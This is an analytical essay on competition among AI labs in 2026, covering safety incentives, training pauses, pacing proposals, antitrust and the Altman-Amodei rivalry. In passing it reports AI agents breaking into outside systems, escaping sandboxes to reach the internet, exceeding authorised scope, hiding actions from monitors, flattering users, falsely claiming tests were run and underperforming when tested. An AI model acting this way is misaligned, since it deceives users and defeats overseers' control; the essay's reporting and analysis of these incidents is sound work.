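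Lab leaders care about more than money, and a large enough disaster would harm them too. But Trout points out that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, so they may underestimate the danger. He also expects labs to spend too little on safety research, because each pays for its own work while competitors share the benefit. An accident at one lab could damage the whole industry's reputation, which gives careful labs a reason to help the others but leaves a careless lab with less reason to improve.

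Users sometimes get a fault corrected quickly. Competition for users helped both to create and to correct a fault in GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model in a way that made it flatter people and agree with bad ideas. Many users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. But the people who tried the new version before launch had seemed to like it, and OpenAI said that training the model on users' thumbs-up ratings might have contributed to the problem.

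Some safety work both protects customers and helps prevent catastrophes. An agent that falsely claims to have tested a program annoys a customer, and the same dishonesty could be dangerous in an agent that helps to train its successor. Other work, such as a filter that stops people from designing biological weapons, does not help honest customers and occasionally blocks their harmless requests. A lab with very satisfied customers may therefore still be poorly prepared for a catastrophe.

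### The Pentagon dispute

DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*, a New York Times report from March, describes a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted contract terms to stop the Pentagon from using its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defence officials objected to a private company trying to control military operations. When Amodei would not give way, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred its technology from all defence contract work.

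Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer by insisting on a limit. Hours after the talks failed, Altman announced that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon. Google's later Pentagon deal, over which Alex Turner resigned, allowed any lawful government use. If Anthropic hoped that other labs would insist on the same terms, Google's deal suggests that not all of them did.

However, Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store in 16 countries, with more than a million downloads a day. At least one OpenAI employee left for Anthropic, and others asked executives whether they had simply given in to the government. Altman admitted that his announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He had said from the start that OpenAI's agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance, and OpenAI added more explicit wording after the criticism. To that extent, public pressure produced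 a small race to the top.

Downloads are a poor measure of Anthropic's gain, because many of the new users may never have paid and the company earns most of its money from businesses. The original contract, worth up to $200 million, was also small next to Anthropic's revenue of about $17 billion in a single quarter later that year. The ban was potentially much more expensive than losing the contract, because it also affected companies that used Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic could still sell to other parts of the government, and in October it expanded its federal business through a new agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for government agencies, according to a headline carried by Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

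The dispute was also unusually easy for the public to follow. People quickly understood what autonomous weapons and surveillance were, and they could show their support by downloading an app. Less visible safety work, such as spending another month testing whether a model could help make a virus, is unlikely to attract a million new users a day.

### Does caution survive when it is expensive?

Whether rivalry strengthens or weakens safety depends largely on whether labs keep up good safety practices that are expensive. Many of the practices that have spread so far are fairly cheap. Publishing a framework costs little compared with training a model, and Anthropic says it introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons "at reasonable costs".

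Researchers can also reduce the computation a safeguard needs. In early 2025, Anthropic described its first constitutional classifiers, which filter dangerous requests and answers. They added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model. A year later, Anthropic reported a version that added about 1%. Rivals have much less reason to refuse the newer version, so publishing it could do more for safety across the industry than promising to use the original.

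OpenAI's new monitoring uses much more compute, with an overhead that Constantin puts at about 20%. If that applied to all of a lab's work, the lab could do about a sixth less with the same chips. OpenAI accepted this overhead after a serious and embarrassing accident, so the real test of whether rivalry weakens safety will come if a competitor gains ground by monitoring less.

Anthropic's public safety goals are a less demanding test. In February, the company replaced some of its firm commitments with targets that it grades itself on. One was to build an internal system at least as good at getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it pays to try. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this target on 6 October, almost three months early. That suggests a lab can make progress without a binding promise. However, Anthropic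 judged the result itself, and the work did not require it to stop training or selling anything.

Delaying a model hurts a lab more than any of these measures, because the lab may lose customers and researchers to a competitor while it waits. Anthropic chose to delay its next training run in November, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it did so while under pressure to meet Wall Street's expectations. Still, a company with more than $100 billion in the bank can bear a few weeks' delay much more easily than an indefinite pause while competitors catch up.

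### A slower race or one more runner?

A careful lab can improve its competitors' behaviour and still make the world less safe if its presence speeds them up. Anthropic was aware of this early on, and wrote in March 2023 that it did not want to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities. But a rumour about Claude had already helped hurry OpenAI into launching ChatGPT, and within a year Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4.

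In a simple calculation, suppose that n labs each carry a small risk r of causing a disaster. A new lab is more careful, with a risk of only a × r, and its example lowers each rival's risk by a share f. The total risk falls only if:

f > a / n

If there are three existing labs and the newcomer is half as dangerous as each of them, it has to lower their risk by more than a sixth for total risk to fall. If its arrival also makes them race harder, as the economic models generally predict, it has to lower their risk by more. Nobody has measured how much a newcomer lowers the other labs' risk. The shared ideas in safety frameworks suggest that the reduction is above zero, but they don't show that it reaches a sixth, because a lab can copy the layout of a rival's safety report without becoming much safer.

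The calculation assumes that the careful lab's staff would otherwise have had no effect. Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI, where they could have made it more capable, more cautious or both. Another company with less interest in safety might have taken Anthropic's place. Anthropic also argues that it needs frontier models to study the dangers they create, which a research institute without the money to train them could not do as well.

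Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while also racing to the top on safety, which encourages other labs to do both. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate. He adds that Amodei himself accepts that a lab could set an example from second place. Doing so might preserve much of the benefit while putting less pressure on the leader, but Anthropic would find it hard to afford because it signed its compute contracts on the assumption that customers will keep paying for its newest models.

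## Whether competing labs can slow down together

Calls to pause AI development go back at least to 2023, but the leading labs carried on. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their own work, sometimes for weeks.

| When | What the lab held back | For how long | Reason it gave | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some work on GPT-6 Astra, reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the models meant for release; until 28 August for the largest run | Possible critical cyber capability, and a break-in by its agents | Meta released Muse Glimmer and xAI released Grok 4.6 |
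| August | Anthropic: its riskier training environments and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks | To improve alignment and security | OpenAI was holding back training too |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Anthropic and Google released new flagships in November |
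| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment | OpenAI proposed limits but announced no delay |

### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents broke into outside systems in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then let this work resume case by case, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 7 August the company also paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called the Astra pause one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a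 model's development for security reasons.

On 18 August, OpenAI described wider measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman said that capabilities had begun to improve much faster and that OpenAI had promised to step in if they outpaced its safety work. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it restarted the large run on 28 August. It began releasing Astra six days later.

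The September pause was broader but shorter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident that led to the pause to 2 September. But counting back 11 days from 1 October gives 20 September, the date Press Trust of India reported at the time.

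OpenAI used those days to have teams of agents attack its own research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped from isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. Its president, Greg Brockman, also said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

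OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", without giving a figure. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on the capabilities index, 11 days of progress is about 0.4 points. The actual loss could be smaller, since researchers could still plan experiments and analyse old ones, or larger if customers left in the meantime.

Reuters reported the cancelled release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead, so the public waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. Cancelling a release may slow research by less than that, because a lab can still use the model internally or build on it.

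### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's August pause covered only part of its training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay to a more important stage, the pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier model, which moved from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment before it started. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing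 clusters for its most sensitive models.

Smaller research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security work was not advanced enough by January. If the next model arrived six weeks late, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 index points of progress. That is a small loss, but it could put Anthropic behind OpenAI, because the two companies' newest models were level in November.

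Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for other labs, five weeks after filing a prospectus in which, by Mowshowitz's summary, it refused to slow down alone. Mowshowitz is a critic, and his summary may be blunter than the filing. The delay seems at odds with that position but is compatible with it, because Anthropic has not promised to keep waiting if a rival pulls ahead. It chose a short delay whose length it controls, and it had already weakened its older pledge to pause.

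### Did the pauses affect rivals?

Rivals kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic held back. 9to5Mac reported Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and 9to5Google reported Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. But OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing advanced models, as The Washington Post noted in a report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Reuters reported Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

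Release dates say little about how a lab reacted, though, because it had probably finished most of the training before the rival's pause. It would be more useful to compare the lab's plans from before the pause with what it did afterwards. Large training runs may start late for ordinary reasons, so a researcher would have to subtract the usual delay:

response = delay after the rival's pause − usual delay

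Suppose a lab's large runs normally start two weeks late, and the next one starts five weeks late after Anthropic's announcement. The measured response would be a three-week slowdown. A difference near zero would mean that the lab had kept to its plan, and a negative difference would mean that it had sped up. The evidence that it had sped up would be stronger if the lab had also shortened its safety tests or moved chips from customers to capability research. One run could be late by coincidence, so the researcher would need dates from several labs.

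A lab that slows down after a rival does may have other reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in August, but both had recently had security incidents, so Anthropic may have been reacting to its own problems instead of OpenAI's pause. Anthropic's November delay is a better test because the company says no incident caused it. If OpenAI or Google now postponed a training run without an incident of its own, that would be fairly good evidence that one lab's restraint can lead others to slow down. Economic models allow for rivals to respond to a slowdown by slowing down or speeding up.

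Labs have copied each other's promises more readily than each other's delays. When Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators in September, Altman almost immediately made the same commitment for OpenAI. Musk replied only that "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he proposed no policy. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), although Meta had just held back a model.

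### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that asked the American government to support an international framework for slowing AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and thought "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one lab from slowing down alone. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, so at least one of the companies under this pressure wanted the government to relieve it.

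The employees asked for a way to slow down but set no measure or limit, and their plan fails if governments won't act. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a more detailed plan. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside each lab, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments. By pacing, he meant giving labs enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming that they had done so, rather than stopping all training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive people and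 carry out cyberattacks, so he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

In his second essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would require labs to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and would let regulators block models they found too dangerous. It would also limit how quickly a lab can use a new model to build the next one. UA.News reports that labs would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to work on its successors, with narrow exceptions for safety work, and that the regulator could extend the wait.

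This rule would slow a lab more if automated research were going well. Suppose that a new model makes research s times as fast, and that the lab keeps working with the old model during a wait of w days. The wait then sets the lab back by:

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

A 90-day wait would delay a lab by 18 days if the new model made research 25% faster, and by 81 days if it made research ten times as fast. The rule would therefore slow ordinary progress only a little, but would slow the runaway progress that worries Amodei much more. But a lab could try to avoid the wait by taking many small steps, each just below the regulator's threshold for "significantly more powerful". It could also describe capability research as safety work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful too.

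To slow the overall pace, Amodei considered limiting the compute that labs spend on capability research, but he preferred to forbid labs from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until they had suitable safeguards. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but labs can get more from the same chips by finding better methods. Limits based on capability avoid that problem, but someone has to decide which tests define the levels, and a model may do badly on a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

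Mowshowitz agrees with much of the plan but doubts that it would bind an uncooperative lab. He thinks a company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed very little. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework for California's law while keeping a different one for its real decisions. Audits would have the same weakness unless a bad result had consequences.

### Embedded evaluators

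An embedded evaluator works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Amodei wants teams from organisations such as METR to check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He takes the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside large banks. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, evaluators who enter by invitation may have to leave if the company changes its mind.

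Early results suggest that such access is useful. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

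The labs have so far given evaluators less access than they promised. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to trade secrets, which even a well-meaning company wants to protect. A lab that kept evaluators away from its most valuable research to protect those secrets could also hide a faster training programme. Evaluators would also need permission to tell outsiders whether the lab was keeping to an agreed pace, because rivals deciding whether to slow down can't rely on a confidential report.

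### Limiting a model's prediction error

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring progress by how well a model predicts text after pretraining. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published figures that labs usually keep secret. OpenAI tests its models on company code kept out of their training data and reports the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−log-perplexity) gives the probability the model typically assigns to the right token.

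| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Benefit from reasoning step by step |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solve open problems in mathematics |
| Next expected stage | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will exceed until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would then set a new limit and a new condition for exceeding it. He thinks the measure would remain useful however much of the research AI systems did themselves. This matters because he expects that AI could produce a burst of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

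He also admits several weaknesses. Labs train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The scores also depend on how each lab's software divides text into tokens. If one lab's software splits a line of code into three tokens and another's splits it into six, two models that predict the whole line equally well will have average errors per token of, say, 1.0 and 0.5. Measuring the error per character would solve that problem, but the labs would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

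A more serious problem is that labs can improve a model without improving its predictions. Reasoning at length before answering makes a model much more capable but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the size of this effect in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave in the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might achieve less, because labs that could no longer improve pretraining would put more people and chips into the later stages.

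The proposal has some support from outside OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate to be one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), neither OpenAI's post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned any other developer agreeing to the plan. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that other labs had not published comparable figures.

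### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman argued more broadly that society should limit how much smarter than people AI becomes. They said labs should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. For the first level, the main condition would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing. They said society could relax the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

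OpenAI had suggested something similar before the pauses of 2026. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) raised the possibility of an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier capabilities and an international body to inspect the most advanced projects.

The newer statement doesn't give a number for the first limit or say who would enforce it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The education writer Stephen Downes dismissed OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, given that OpenAI had just published its own confidential figures, but he has identified the easiest way for the plan to fail. If developers can raise a limit whenever they feel more confident, a lab under commercial pressure has a reason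 to decide early that it is confident enough to do so.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Amodei says the accord also encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

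The accord is voluntary, and a court could not enforce it. It does not limit capability, compute or speed, so a company could comply while training larger models as fast as it could buy chips. An auditor could confirm that the company followed its own procedures without judging whether they were strict enough. No Chinese developer signed it. The accord may still help if labs later agree to slow down, because each will already have an auditor who knows its systems.

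### Would an agreement be legal?

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output or delay products. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the country's carmakers for allegedly conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. A safety motive may not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Labs that privately agreed to postpone training could face a similar case.

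Customers would also have reason to complain if the leading labs agreed to stop improving their models, because the labs could then charge more for the old ones and worry less about a rival overtaking them. A secret agreement among a few companies to slow down would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary cartel.

A lab can lawfully delay its own model, as Anthropic did, and ask the government to restrict all labs. Amodei acknowledged in his first essay that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support, and by November he was asking for a law. Legislation would avoid most of the antitrust problem because the companies would be following a regulator's rules instead of a deal with one another, and it would bind labs that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

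Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that benefit itself. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it in 2025 of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to protect itself from competitors. UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that real capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI regulation openly and with much suspicion. The details of a law would matter more than the motives behind it. Expensive audits for every developer would favour the largest labs, while limits on only the most capable models would mostly restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals.

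### Chinese competitors

Another objection is that Chinese developers would catch up. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so a six-week delay across all the American labs would close an eighth to a quarter of it. A long slowdown could close the rest. If American labs went from gaining 14 index points a year to 10 while Chinese labs kept gaining 14, a lead of eight points would disappear in two years.

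Chinese labs would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from American models and methods. Amodei also wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports, which would make it harder for China to use the time to catch up. These restrictions make his plan safer for American companies but harder for China to accept, since Beijing would have to cooperate on safety with a country that denies it the hardware to compete. The state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. In September, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which may help them respond to an accident but doesn't require either country to train models more slowly.

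Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks this objection is weaker than Amodei suggests, because the American lead is large. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support a pause by everyone, including China.

### Share sales and proof

The timing of Amodei's essays gave sceptics another argument. He published the first while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and some readers took it for marketing. A company that calls its product almost too powerful to release is also telling investors how good it is. The second essay came 11 days after the shares began trading, too late to raise the price of the offering. The delay it described also required a real sacrifice, unlike a general call for caution. Even so, a lab that was short of chips or struggling with a new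 design could present an unavoidable delay as a choice made for safety.

Outsiders cannot rule this out because they cannot see when a lab planned to start a training run or how it is using its chips. Altman and Brockman complained about the same problem from inside the industry, writing that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's schedules and computing logs could check whether it had planned to begin pretraining in November. The evaluator could also check whether the chips set aside for that run were idle, serving customers or running the smaller experiments that Anthropic allowed to continue.

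## How journalists and historians describe the rivalry

Much of what outsiders know about the labs' decisions comes from journalists, who disagree about why the labs compete. Some blame the ambitions and quarrels of a few people. Others think the same kind of competition would have followed no matter who tried to build AGI, because anyone who tried would have needed so much money and computing power.

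### Six books

Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021) is an early history of the field. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* followed in 2024, and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* came out in May 2025. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) tells the story of Hassabis and DeepMind. Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* appeared in October 2026.

| Author | What drove the competition | Sources |
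|---|---|---|
| Metz | A few researchers' ambition, and companies bidding for them | More than 400 people over eight years |
| Olson | The need for money, which put idealists under Google's and Microsoft's control | Her own reporting on the industry |
| Hao | A business model that needs ever more data, labour, land and power | About 260 people; OpenAI did not cooperate |
| Hagey | Altman's ambition and gift for making deals | More than 250 interviews, including some with Altman |
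| Mallaby | Scientific curiosity and the desire to win | More than 30 hours with Hassabis, among others |
| Roose | Founders' belief in AGI and distrust of one another | More than 150 people, and internal emails |

Metz opens his book with the 2012 auction of a company that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had formed with two students. The company had no products, but Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid for it. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he wanted to work at Google. The auction illustrates Metz's view that companies were competing for a handful of people whose ideas others had long dismissed. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer, has complained for years that histories of the field credit Hinton and his colleagues with other people's work. If he is right, progress depended less on those few people than Metz suggests.

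Olson portrays Altman and Hassabis as idealists who needed money and gradually lost control to Microsoft and Google. Some of her best evidence comes from her earlier reporting on DeepMind's long negotiations for legal independence, which failed in 2021. Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times complained that she never asked whether AI was worth fighting over. Her explanation also makes the founders seem more passive than they were. Emails released because of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show its leaders arguing in 2017 about a for-profit company and who would control it, two years before Microsoft invested.

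Hao compares OpenAI to a colonial empire because it takes resources from people who have little say. She thinks its leaders chose to build ever larger models and that rivals followed. She has unusually many sources inside the company. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* notes that her extract in The Atlantic drew on more than 90 current and former employees. But in late 2025 the blogger Andy Masley found that she had overstated a planned Google data centre's water use relative to a Chilean town's by a factor of about 1,000. Hao acknowledged a confusion between litres and cubic metres and issued a correction. The mistake affects one of her examples of environmental harm, but not her reporting on OpenAI's leaders.

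Before the two 2025 books appeared, Altman said that OpenAI had participated in Hagey's but not Hao's, and that no book would get everything right. Despite this cooperation, Hagey reported in detail why OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him in 2023, including senior colleagues' complaints that he had misled people.

Mallaby relied more heavily on his subject. He had more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Those conversations are very good evidence of how Hassabis sees his own motives. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review in The Spectator, emphasizes Hassabis's hope of building a machine to fill a place once given to God. Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026), written for the engineering magazine IEEE Micro, adds a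 less lofty motive, the desire to win, which "often takes over events", and describes every leader in the book as fiercely competitive.

The same review criticizes Mallaby for saying little about how discoveries became Google products and for leaving out public funding. In 2009, the US National Science Foundation gave Fei-Fei Li half a million dollars for ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that Hinton's team used for its 2012 breakthrough. A history focused on founders and investors can easily miss such a grant, although every lab benefited from it.

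### The Altman–Amodei feud

In 2026 several newspapers and magazines attributed the competition to Altman and Amodei's dislike of each other. In an investigation republished by BNN Bloomberg, Reuters called the tension between them "the driving force" in the AI revolution and compared it to the quarrels between Musk and Jeff Bezos and between Bill Gates and Steve Jobs. The New York Times, in an article reprinted by DT Next, described a "deeply personal feud".

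In March, Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, that Amodei had compared the legal battle between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and had likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies. Anthropic staff call their company the "healthy alternative", and the company ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. In April, after an attack on his home, Altman said that the way Anthropic talked about OpenAI did not help.

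The best-known scene took place at an AI summit in New Delhi in February. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the technology leaders joined hands and raised them, but Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, only touched elbows. Newspapers treated this as proof of the feud. Mint's *'Why argue with someone you don't trust?'* reports that Amodei blamed poor organisation, saying Modi had suddenly told everyone to hold hands. His explanation is hard to accept in full, since the others on stage managed to do so. Even so, the gesture shows only that the two men dislike each other, not how fast their companies train models.

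The feud may have affected when Anthropic and OpenAI tried to sell shares. Executives at both companies pressed their bankers for information about the other's plans, according to Reuters, and some banks set up internal barriers to stop leaks. Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. But companies that want the same investors have reason to track each other's plans and time their filings in response, even if their leaders get on well.

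The feud between Altman and Amodei explains only part of the competition, because labs also made important decisions for other reasons. Google and OpenAI declared their "code reds" in response to each other's products, and Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta's lab after a disappointing model.

### Why Anthropic's founders left

Personal quarrels had their clearest effect in the split that created Anthropic, which journalists have described in detail. They agree that a group around Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they no longer trusted its leaders, but disagree about what mattered most.

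Amodei says the two sides had different visions and that he didn't trust the people he was arguing with. In a 2024 interview cited by Exame's *Os dissidentes do ChatGPT*, he rejected the common story that the group was rebelling against OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Hao also puts the disagreement about danger first. In her chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025), she writes that Amodei took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation very seriously, and therefore saw Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal, and his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, as a threat to humanity.

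Hagey accepts that safety mattered but also describes years of fights over power and credit. In 2018 Altman promised Amodei that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him if he did a bad job. Later, Amodei and his sister Daniela kept Brockman off the language-model project. Amodei was also angry that nobody had told him about a meeting with Barack Obama. Altman also accused the Amodeis of organising complaints against him and named an executive as his source. Daniela called in the executive, who denied it, and Altman then denied having said so. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* concludes from Hagey's report that the break "ran deeper than ideology".

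Roose traces the distrust to a plan from 2017, when Musk was withdrawing and OpenAI needed money. 龙, in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, summarises his account in The Atlantic. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* covers The New Yorker's version. Together with Hagey's article and OpenAI's denial, they give four descriptions of one idea:

| Account | What OpenAI considered | How the idea ended |
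|---|---|---|
| Hagey | Selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council | Staff discussed it only briefly |
| The New Yorker | Playing governments, including China's and Russia's, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war | Employees talked of resigning |
| Roose | Auctioning rights to future AGI to the United States and other powers | Microsoft provided money instead |
| OpenAI | Becoming an international project, but never selling AGI to a country | It considered this only briefly |

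The journalists' accounts are similar enough to make it likely that executives discussed some sale to governments. In December 2017, Amodei emailed the executives that the plan would intensify an arms race. His email is better evidence of his motives than anything he has said since founding a competitor, because he wrote it three years before he left.

Amodei's demands in late 2020 are harder to interpret. According to Hagey, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, and Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. He could have made these demands because he wanted more power or because he thought Altman was hiding dangers from the board.

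Two other details favour the safety explanation. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的"抽象"B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, reports that before GPT-3's training had begun, Amodei's safety team feared the model might reach AGI. Their concern delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by months. Znews' *Cuộc đối đầu lớn nhất trong giới AI*, an article about Roose's book, says that Amodei considered moving to DeepMind because he valued its safety research. His colleague Jared Kaplan then suggested starting a company. Someone who mainly wanted to be in charge would have had little reason to join a lab that Google owned and Hassabis ran.

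OpenAI's need for far more money than donors would give explains what the two sides were arguing about, since each possible source, whether Musk, governments or Microsoft, might have demanded some control. The people who left faced the same problem even before they resigned. They were using a secret Slack group to discuss where to find money and how many chips they needed, according to 凤凰网's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another retelling of Roose's article.

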